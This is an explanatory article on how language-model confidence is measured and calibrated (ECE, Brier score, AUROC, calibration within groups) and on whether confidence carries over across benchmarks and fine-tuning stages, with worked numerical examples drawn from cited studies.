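# Is a language model's confidence one general property or specific to each task? How confidence carries over between benchmarks and training stages

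## What confidence is, and what it would mean for it to be global

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots answer questions this way, one token at a time. Because the program works with probabilities, its answers carry more or less confidence, which researchers express as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Confidence is useful when it matches how often the answers are correct, because a person can then rely on answers given with 95% confidence and check those given with 40%.

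Researchers usually check this match on one set of questions and at one point in a model's development. A hospital that sees a good result on a science quiz needs to know whether the model's confidence is as reliable on questions about patients. A developer who checked the match before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, needs to know whether the result still holds afterwards.

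### Three ways to obtain a confidence

A quiz question asks which planet has the shortest day, and the options are A (Earth), B (Jupiter), C (Saturn) and D (Mars). The model computes a score for each of the four letters as the next token. Suppose the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 0. To turn them into probabilities, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four. This gives 0.09, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03. The model picks B, and its answer probability is 0.64. B is correct, but the calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a model with worse training data could give Saturn a probability of 0.64.

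*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes this way of reading confidence from the option probabilities. It also describes a variant for open questions, which have no lettered options to compare. The model first writes an answer and is then asked, in a second prompt, whether that answer is true. The probability of "true" serves as the confidence. Mean confidence is the average answer probability over a whole set of questions, and this is what *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models change between training stages, calls confidence.

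A user can also ask the model for an answer and the chance that it is correct, and the model might write "Jupiter, 90%". This percentage is the model's stated confidence. It is generated text like any other, and it need not equal the 0.64. How the two relate is an open question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two rival accounts, one in which stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities and another in which it comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

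The remaining method is to ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it chooses tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If seven of the ten answers are Jupiter, the agreement among samples is 0.7. This takes ten runs where the other methods take one or two, but it works even when a model's owner does not reveal the probabilities.

So a single question can yield 0.64, 0.90 and 0.70, and real models show similar gaps. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models on factual and mathematical questions. Stated confidence was almost unrelated to the agreement among samples (a correlation of about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match). It also changed with the form of the request. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000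 cases, but in 27% of those cases they chose not to answer when a wrong answer would lose points. None of the methods is clearly the best. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a correlation with being right of 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

One weakness of answer probability is that it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Averaged over five models and four sets of questions, the probability of the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The answers' ranking by probability also changed, so the effect was more than a change of scale. Comparing a model's confidence on two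 tasks therefore requires the same method and the same kind of prompt for both. Otherwise, the difference may come from the measurement.

### Calibration and discrimination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If mean confidence on a benchmark is 80% and accuracy is 60%, the model has an overconfidence gap of 20 points. A negative gap means underconfidence. Calibration is easy to check because the standard measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for each question. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticize researchers for regularly releasing new models and benchmarks without checking it.

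Calibration does not measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. Another model is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident by 8 points, but a user can tell which answers to check. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between absolute confidence, which has to match how often the model is right, and relative confidence, which only has to rank the answers correctly.

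An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues closely matches the imagined case. The models answered 28% of 842 questions correctly, and stated confidence had the smallest calibration error of the methods compared because it stayed near 28% from question to question. Agreement among samples had a larger calibration error but about twice the power of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones.

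The two properties also differ in how easily a developer can fix them. If a model's confidence is too high, the developer only needs to rescale it. But rescaling does not change how the answers rank by confidence, so it cannot help a model that gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers adjust a model to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages, code and reference works. They then continue training on a much smaller set of example instructions with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and developers shift the model towards the kind preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a solution that passed an automatic check.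 A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), bases the reward on people's comparisons. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Each stage can disturb confidence because it changes the underlying probabilities. Pretraining favours probabilities that match how often a token actually follows, while the later stages favour answers that a rater likes or a checker accepts, which does not by itself keep the probabilities in line with accuracy. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) name RLHF as one procedure that can alter a model's internal uncertainty in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on how models assess themselves. SFT alone can also alter it, and Fan and colleagues found that confidence patterns survived SFT less well in the larger of their two model sizes.

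### Three senses of "global"

Fan and colleagues contrast a uniform pattern of calibration with one specific to each task. But a model's confidence can be uniform, or global, in different ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

One way confidence could be global is for a model to be too confident everywhere or too cautious everywhere. If its confidence were task-specific, it might instead overrate itself on trivia and underrate itself on law. To tell these apart, researchers compute the overconfidence gap on many benchmarks and check whether it keeps its sign and rough size. Mean confidence alone would be misleading, because a model that knows more should be more confident on every benchmark. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 was below its accuracy on all four types of question. That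 fits a shared level, though four types of short quiz question are a narrow range. Results for the largest model in *Zuse* (2026), a family built for European languages, were more mixed, with the level carrying over between languages but not between tasks. The gap varied between languages by little more than chance would produce, but ranged from 7 points under to 9 points over depending on the source of the questions.

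A shared correction is a single adjustment that calibrates the model on every task. The usual adjustment is temperature, a number by which the program divides the scores before turning them into probabilities. At temperature 2, the planet scores become 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the probability of Jupiter drops from 0.64 to 0.46, though it remains the most likely answer. If corrections are task-specific, trivia may need a temperature of 2 and arithmetic one of 0.8. Researchers can test this by fitting the temperature on one task, applying it to another, and comparing the remaining error with the error left by a temperature fitted on the second task. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of this type on 14 pairs of model and task. One temperature for all pairs left an average distance of 0.157 between confidence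 and accuracy, one per task left 0.155, and one for each pair left 0.072. A universal temperature clearly does badly. The comparison did not include one temperature per model, used on all of that model's tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from fitting the temperature to the model and how much from also fitting it to the task.

Confidence is global if the same cue, inside the model or in its output, marks right answers on every task. It could instead depend on local cues, perhaps the familiarity of a name for questions of fact and something quite different for a calculation. Researchers can test for a shared cue by training a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to predict right and wrong answers in history, then applying it unchanged to arithmetic. If it still separates right from wrong answers there, the two tasks share a cue. If it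 does no better than chance, the cue it found was local. The same test can be applied to a model trained to state its confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), such training on one set of questions did little to improve how well the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on another.

This test can be hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a probe may pick up the wording of the question rather than anything the model has worked out. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. For most of the factual tasks, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did as well as probes of the model's early layers. Second, a shared signal may separate right answers from wrong ones better in some subjects than in others. Cacioli found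 that answer probability was least informative on science and technology questions in all four models tested, but the same signal could still be present in every subject and be weaker where wrong answers closely resemble right ones.

An invented example shows how one sense can apply without another. Two models each answer 100 trivia questions and 100 arithmetic questions. On each task, half of each model's answers have one confidence level and the other half have a lower one.

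| Model and task | Higher-confidence half | Lower-confidence half | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, trivia | at 90%: 45 of 50 right | at 70%: 15 of 50 right | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| P, arithmetic | at 90%: 30 of 50 right | at 70%: 30 of 50 right | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Q, trivia | at 90%: 35 of 50 right | at 60%: 20 of 50 right | 75% | 55% | +20 |
| Q, arithmetic | at 80%: 45 of 50 right | at 50%: 30 of 50 right | 65% | 75% | −10 |

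Model P has a shared level, with a gap of 20 points on both tasks. Its confidence is a good cue on trivia but no cue on arithmetic. It also lacks a shared correction, since an answer at 90% needs no change on trivia but should drop to 60% on arithmetic. Model Q lacks a shared level because it is too confident on trivia and too cautious on arithmetic. Its confidence still works as a cue on both tasks, since its higher-confidence answers are correct 30 percentage points more often than its lower-confidence ones on each. Q also needs a separate correction for each task. Subtracting 20 points on trivia and adding 10 on arithmetic makes its calibration perfect and keeps its confidence useful. For P on arithmetic, the best available correction is to put 60% on every answer.

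### The same question about people

Psychologists have long argued over whether people judge their own performance with one general faculty or with a separate one for each kind of task. Liu and colleagues ask the same question about language models. They knew of no work that had examined whether a single global mechanism underlies the models' self-assessment.

Studies of people usually test many individuals on several tasks and check whether those who do well, or feel sure, on one also do so on the others. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, gave 181 students tasks in word memory, general knowledge, visual perception and mentally manipulating letters and numbers. Students who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others. Their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, adjusted for skill at the task, also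 correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, the exception being word memory and visual perception. The strength of these correlations varied, and the researchers concluded that both general and specific processes play a part. A later study of 327 people, *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, found a larger difference between the two measures. Average confidence correlated at 0.65 between memory and perception, while the adjusted ability to tell right from wrong answers correlated at only 0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence that people have a general level of confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have a general ability to tell when they are right.

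Studies of language models can use this method by treating each model as a participant, but they rarely have as many participants as studies of people. Mazancieux and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that correlations are seldom stable with fewer than 150 participants. Fan and colleagues had nine models at each size, and models of the same size differed only in their mix of pretraining text.

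## How the match between confidence and accuracy is measured

To test whether a model's confidence carries over from one task to another, researchers first need to measure how well it matches accuracy on a single task. They mostly use four metrics, and a model can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures, computed on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions, five with a confidence of 0.90 and five with a confidence of 0.30.

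| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| All (mean 0.60) | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |

The overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. The model's confidence is too high on half of its answers and too low on the other half, and the two errors cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by dropping the sign. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the distances, with larger bins counting for more:

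ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. For the ten answers, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

Real confidences take many different values, so researchers have to choose how to bin them. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, use bins with equal numbers of answers and warn that some choices can hide miscalibration. For example, putting all ten answers above in a single bin would give an ECE of 0. The effect seems to be small among reasonable choices. When Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three alternatives, their measured difference between two kinds of confidence changed by 0.027 or less on average.

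The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c_i of each answer and its mark z_i, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier = (1 / n) × sum of (c_i − z_i)²

In the example, each right answer at 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.30, each right answer adds 0.49 and each wrong one adds 0.09. The total is 2.10, so the Brier score is 0.21. Lower scores are better. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) splits it into the average squared calibration error, 0.01 here, and the variation in correctness among answers with the same confidence, 0.20 here.

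AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

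Two changes that a developer could make to the confidences show how the measures differ. The first lowers 0.90 to 0.80 and raises 0.30 to 0.40. The second assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer.

| Confidences | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 (original) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

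The last row has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its Brier score is worse than that of the original confidences, so a lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration.

### Errors that cancel between tasks

ECE stops errors from cancelling between bins, but they can still cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions and 100 arithmetic questions, all with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 95 right in trivia and 65 in arithmetic. Overall, it gets 160 of 200 right, or 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0. Measured separately, each task has an ECE of 0.15, because the model is underconfident by 0.15 on trivia and overconfident by 0.15 on arithmetic.

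Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, use a smaller example with the same accuracies to point out that someone who asks only the harder kind of question sees a confidence of 80% but gets a right answer 65% of the time. Like the invented model Q, this model has no shared level. No shared correction that uses confidence alone can help it, because it would have to turn 80% into both 95% and 65%.

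Li and colleagues found this in LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, when they measured its answer probabilities on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from abstract algebra to law. The model's ECE was lower on all subjects together than on most subjects alone. In one mixture of five subjects, the pooled ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology was about three and a half times as high.

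Some of that difference may come from chance. If a subject's 100 questions are spread over ten bins, each bin has about ten answers. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a typical bin at 80% confidence would differ from its confidence by about 0.10, and ECE counts that gap as calibration error. Small subjects therefore look worse than a large pool even when the model is equally well calibrated on both. Li and colleagues noticed irregular curves in the small MMLU samples, but they found the same pattern in a larger dataset, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

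Pooling can also hide errors when the confidence comes from a separate program. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a program that predicts, early in a model's attempt at a long task, how the attempt will end. After an adjustment for how common each outcome was, the pooled gaps were 0.017 for success and 0.042 for failure, but three of the individual combinations of target and outcome had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142.

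### Calibration within groups

The formal answer to this problem is to require calibration in every group of questions. Ordinary calibration means that, for every confidence value p,

P(right, given confidence p) = p

Calibration within groups adds the group g to the condition:

P(right, given confidence p and group g) = p, for every p and every g

Manggala and colleagues call this QA-calibration. They measure how far a model departs from it in the same way as ECE, but compare confidence with accuracy separately in each group. For the trivia and arithmetic questions, this error is 0.15, although the pooled ECE was 0.

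Their groups are based on meaning rather than subject labels. A small language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm groups items with similar lists. On MMLU, the stated confidence of Mistral, an open model, had an error of 0.639 within these groups. A single correction curve for all questions reduced the error to 0.258, and a correction that could differ between groups reduced it to 0.149. The group-specific method was expected to have some advantage, because only it used the groups. But the error remaining after the single correction suggests that Mistral's stated confidence needed different corrections for different kinds of question.

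Groups can also overlap. A question may belong to both the mathematics group and the high-school group, so correcting the confidence for one group changes it for the other. Multicalibration, which Detommaso and colleagues adapted from work on demographic groups, requires calibration in all the groups at once. Their basic algorithm searches for the combination of group and confidence level where the error matters most, given its size and the number of answers. It then shifts those confidences to match the accuracy there and searches again. Each shift can disturb another group, but the process provably stops after a limited number of rounds.

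The guarantee is weaker for small groups. The algorithm stops when the average squared error in every group is below α / P(g), where α is a tolerance that the developer sets and P(g) is the share of questions in the group. With α at 0.001, a group with half of all questions can still have a typical error of about 0.04 in confidence, compared with about 0.32 for a group with 1% of them.

The amount of data also limits how finely anyone can check calibration. Manggala and colleagues derived how many marked answers each bin needs to guarantee, with high probability, that its error stays within 0.10. For a set of 5,000 marked answers, they recommend about 400 per bin, and every group needs its own bins. Many benchmarks have fewer than 400 questions per subject, so claims about calibration in narrow subjects often have too little data behind them for this guarantee.

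Li and colleagues tried to avoid needing marked answers for each new group of questions. They trained a second model to predict, from 20 of a group's questions without their answers, how accurate the main model would be above each level of confidence. They trained it on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% abstract algebra and 20% virology, and tested the method on new mixtures of MMLU subjects.

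| Average ECE on new mixtures | PaLM 2 Large (Google) | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Temperature fitted on 20 marked answers | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Prediction from 20 unmarked questions | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| Curve computed from the true answers | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Using one temperature for all subjects helped little or not at all, which is evidence against a shared correction of that simple kind. The prediction from unlabeled questions did better, so the kind of question helps indicate how far to trust the model. But it closed only about a fifth of the gap to the best possible result for PaLM 2 and less than two fifths for LLaMA.

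A division by subject may also be too coarse. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a predictor of whether answers by the open model Qwen3-8B were correct, which they had already corrected within each topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted chance of 70–80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning and 90.6% when it had not, although the predicted chance was almost the same for both groups.

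Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four benchmarks. Groups based on the reasoning alone, with no topic labels, also improved calibration within topics. The apparent differences between topics may therefore come partly from how the model reasons about them. If so, a correction that accounts for the reasoning might work across tasks where one based only on confidence fails.

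### Finding regions that nobody named

All of these methods need someone to define the groups or the rule that forms them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) instead uses the errors to search for the groups.

The measurement starts with the difference between the mark (1 or 0) and the model's confidence on each question. A single difference is weak evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model that is 70% confident is still wrong 30% of the time. Averages over similar questions are more informative, but they depend on what counts as similar. A small neural network therefore uses the language model's internal activity at the end of each question to place that question in a new space. Training rewards arrangements in which the local averages are far from zero, so questions on which the model is overconfident end up apart from those on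 which it is underconfident. A penalty on very small neighbourhoods keeps the network from isolating single questions and treating luck as a pattern. On artificial data with three known regions, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors.

The researchers then applied the method to 12 language models and four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairs. Three datasets had multiple-choice questions, and in the fourth the models judged which of two responses people preferred. The researchers marked a region as overconfident or underconfident if the estimated error was larger than 0.05, and measured calibration there on questions they had not used for training. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than on the whole test set. In those 18 pairs, the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average.

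In the other 30 pairs the difference was below 0.06, and some models were overconfident in much the same way throughout a dataset. A model's confidence can therefore be off by roughly the same amount across one dataset, but this depends on the model and the dataset. The researchers also compared their local correction with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve from old to new confidence. Both improved calibration overall but often made it worse on questions where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in the overconfident and underconfident regions without making calibration worse elsewhere.

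The study included only models without post-training, and each region lies within a single dataset. The study does not explain why a model is miscalibrated in a region or show whether the same regions would appear in another dataset.

### What a correlation across benchmarks can show

Fan and colleagues use a different measure, accuracy-confidence alignment, or r_align. For one model, they take its accuracy a_i and mean confidence c_i on each benchmark and compute the ordinary correlation between the two:

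r_align = sum of (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / √[sum of (a_i − ā)² × sum of (c_i − c̄)²]

The bars mark averages over the benchmarks. The result is 1 if confidence rises linearly with accuracy and −1 if it falls linearly as accuracy rises. Fan and colleagues treat r_align as a proxy for global calibration, and interpret a high value as a sign that the model is confident when right and uncertain when wrong. Three invented models show why either interpretation can be wrong.

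| Model | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Mean confidence | Gaps | r_align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.60, 0.80, 1.00 | +0.30, +0.30, +0.30 | 1 |
| S | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.72, 0.70 | +0.04, 0, −0.04 | −1 |
| T | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | +0.20, +0.10, 0 | 1 |

Model R has the best possible r_align but is overconfident by 30 points on every benchmark. Model S has the worst possible r_align, but its ECE is never above 0.04, which is close to perfect, if it gives every answer the mean confidence for that answer's benchmark. This happens because r_align subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, so it stays the same if we add 0.30 to every confidence or halve the differences between benchmarks. r_align also cannot establish a shared level, since Model T's gap shrinks from 20 points to zero while its correlation stays at 1.

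r_align also does not measure whether confidence separates right from wrong answers within a benchmark, because the formula uses only the averages. If model R gives the same confidence to all answers within each benchmark, its AUROC is 0.5 on every benchmark. Model S could have the same averages and an AUROC of 1 on every benchmark, for instance if its confidence were always 0.80 on right answers and about 0.60, 0.51 and 0.42 on wrong answers in the three benchmarks.

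A set of benchmarks with different numbers of answer options can produce a positive r_align even if the model guesses blindly. Blind guesses are right about half the time on questions with two options and a quarter of the time on questions with four. If the option probabilities add up to 1, the selected option must also have a probability of at least 0.50 with two options and 0.25 with four. The commonsense category of Fan and colleagues mixes yes-or-no questions with questions that have five options.

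The other problem is that each category has only four to seven benchmarks. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 with four benchmarks and 0.75 with seven. Science has four, so its reported value of about 0.8 would not be significant for a single model. The r_align value still describes whether a model tends to be more confident on the benchmarks where it is more accurate.

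### How accuracy alone changes the score

ECE has a weakness of its own when researchers compare models or tasks that differ in accuracy. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with accuracy a. All answers fall into one bin, whose mean confidence is q and whose accuracy is a, so the formula reduces to

ECE = |a − q|

For the Brier score, a share a of the answers is right and adds (1 − q)² each, while the rest add q² each:

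Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to show that a model can improve its score without changing how it assigns confidence. At q = 0.90, a model with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33, while a model with 80% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.17. AUROC is 0.5 for both, because neither model's confidence helps to identify wrong answers. If a model is underconfident, higher accuracy increases its ECE because accuracy moves further above q.

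The same pattern appeared when Yang and colleagues tested real models. Across 40 comparisons of two models on a dataset, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE, so the more accurate model tended to look better calibrated. They therefore recommend comparing models only after equalizing accuracy.

A model that always reports 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on trivia if its accuracy there is 85%, and 0.40 on hard mathematics if its accuracy there is 50%. Its calibration is task-specific only because the tasks differ in difficulty, since its confidence is the same on both. Readers of a table of ECE values cannot distinguish this model from one whose confidence changes with the task unless the researchers also report accuracy and mean confidence.

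### How the prompt can reverse a comparison

The prompt matters as well as the choice of measure. Kim and Kang found that the probability of the same answer depends on whether it follows the bare question or the prompt that originally produced it. This can also change which of two signals looks better. In the same experiment, the researchers compared answer probability with stated confidence for 20 pairs of model and question set. Because the answers were free text, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the answer probability.

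After the bare question, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than answer probability did, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57. After the original prompt, the average AUROC for answer probability rose to 0.76, higher than that for stated confidence. The better signal changed in 13 of the 20 comparisons, 8 of them by a margin too large to be chance and 5 by a margin that could be chance.

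Changes in ECE also cancelled in the average, so the ECE of answer probability averaged 0.31 with either prompt. In the individual comparisons, the difference in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.29 on average, about as much as its original size of 0.30, and which signal was better again changed in 8 of the 20. The direction of the change depended on accuracy, as expected from the formula |a − q|. Answer probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt. The original prompt therefore usually gave better calibration where the model was right more than half the time, and never where it was right less than half the time.

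Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, was enough to erase stated confidence's lead in AUROC. Other choices mattered less, though some could still change which kind of confidence did better. Using only the first token's probability, instead of the mean over all tokens, changed the difference in ECE by about 0.05 after the bare question. A stricter rule for marking answers as right changed that difference by 0.18 after the bare question and by less than 0.01 after the original prompt.

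Multiple-choice questions were less sensitive to the prompt. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, the signal with the better AUROC never changed, and the difference in ECE changed by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.34 on one set of questions and 0.15 on the other. Comparisons based on lettered options are therefore safer than those based on free text, though the prompt can still affect them.

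## Whether confidence rankings survive fine-tuning

A developer choosing among several pretrained models may want to know whether the most confident one will stay so after fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on different data, fine-tuning them all on the same examples, and comparing their scores before and after. Confidence rankings survived fine-tuning better than accuracy rankings in the smaller models, but less well in the larger ones.

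### The design of the experiment

The researchers pretrained nine models at each of two sizes, 240 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each of the nine used a different mixture of web pages, program code and reference material such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. The web pages came from one of three collections, each used in three proportions. RefinedWeb applies little filtering for quality, FineWeb-Edu keeps mainly educational pages, and DCLM selects pages using a model's quality scores.

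| Proportions | Web pages | Code | Reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Code-heavy | 25% | 45% | 30% |

The share of reference material rises with the share of code, so it is hard to say why one model is more confident than another. But we don't need to know the cause to tell whether the difference survives fine-tuning.

Each model processed about 210 billion tokens in pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned it on Tulu-v2-mix, a public collection of example instructions and answers. They made five passes through the collection for the small models and ten for the large ones, at half the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. The two sizes therefore differ in fine-tuning as well as in number of parameters.

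The researchers tested 36 models, 18 before fine-tuning and 18 after, on the same 20 benchmarks. Seven benchmarks cover common sense, such as how everyday objects behave, and four cover school science. Four test inference, mostly whether one sentence follows from another. The other five test semantics, such as whether two questions mean the same thing.

All the benchmarks offer a fixed set of possible answers. The researchers computed the probability of each answer given the prompt and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. They measured confidence as the mean answer probability on each benchmark, so the experiment doesn't test stated confidence.

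### From nine pairs of scores to one number

For each benchmark and each size, the researchers had nine accuracies after pretraining and nine after fine-tuning. The cross-stage correlation measures how closely the two sets agree. If a_m is the accuracy of the model with data mixture m after pretraining, and a′_m its accuracy after fine-tuning, then

r_acc = sum of (a_m − ā)(a′_m − ā′) / √[sum of (a_m − ā)² × sum of (a′_m − ā′)²]

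The bars mark averages over the nine models. The correlation for confidence has the same form, with mean confidence c in place of accuracy:

r_conf = sum of (c_m − c̄)(c′_m − c̄′) / √[sum of (c_m − c̄)² × sum of (c′_m − c̄′)²]

The invented scores below show the calculation for confidence on one benchmark. Average confidence is 44% after pretraining and 55% after fine-tuning, and the two "distance" columns show how far each model is from those averages.

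| Model | Confidence before | Confidence after | Distance before | Distance after | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | −4 | −3 | 12 |
| 2 | 41% | 51% | −3 | −4 | 12 |
| 3 | 42% | 55% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 43% | 53% | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 44% | 56% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 45% | 58% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 46% | 54% | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 8 | 47% | 59% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 48% | 57% | 4 | 2 | 8 |

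The products add up to 47. The squared distances add up to 60 both before and after fine-tuning, so the correlation is 47 / √(60 × 60), or 0.78. Most models keep roughly the same rank, but model 9 drops from most confident to third and model 7 drops from third to sixth.

Fine-tuning raised every model's confidence in this example, by 11 points on average, but the correlation doesn't measure that increase. A high correlation means that the models kept their positions relative to each other, but all nine could still have become badly overconfident.

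### Results on each benchmark

In the small models, the cross-stage correlation averaged 0.66 for confidence and 0.49 for accuracy over the 20 benchmarks, and confidence had the higher correlation on 14 of them. In the large models, the averages were 0.41 for confidence and 0.59 for accuracy, and accuracy had the higher correlation on 15 benchmarks, with one tie. The main text of the paper gives slightly different averages, with the same pattern.

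Six of the benchmarks show how much the results vary.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy, 240M | Confidence, 240M | Accuracy, 1B | Confidence, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest ending of a passage | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PIQA | Reason about everyday objects | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| SIQA | Reason about social situations | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| WinoGrande | Work out whom or what a pronoun refers to | −0.31 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
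| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | −0.34 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| MultiRC | Answer questions that draw on several sentences | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

On HellaSwag, fine-tuning barely changed either ranking at either model size. The data mixture strongly affected results on this benchmark. Small models trained on more code had lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.94), and the differences remained after fine-tuning.

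WinoGrande shows the largest difference in how well the accuracy and confidence rankings survived fine-tuning. Among the small models, the confidence ranking stayed almost intact while the accuracy ranking partly reversed, so a developer could have predicted which model would end up most confident but not which would be most accurate. The opposite happened among the large models on SIQA, where the accuracy ranking survived well and the confidence ranking partly reversed.

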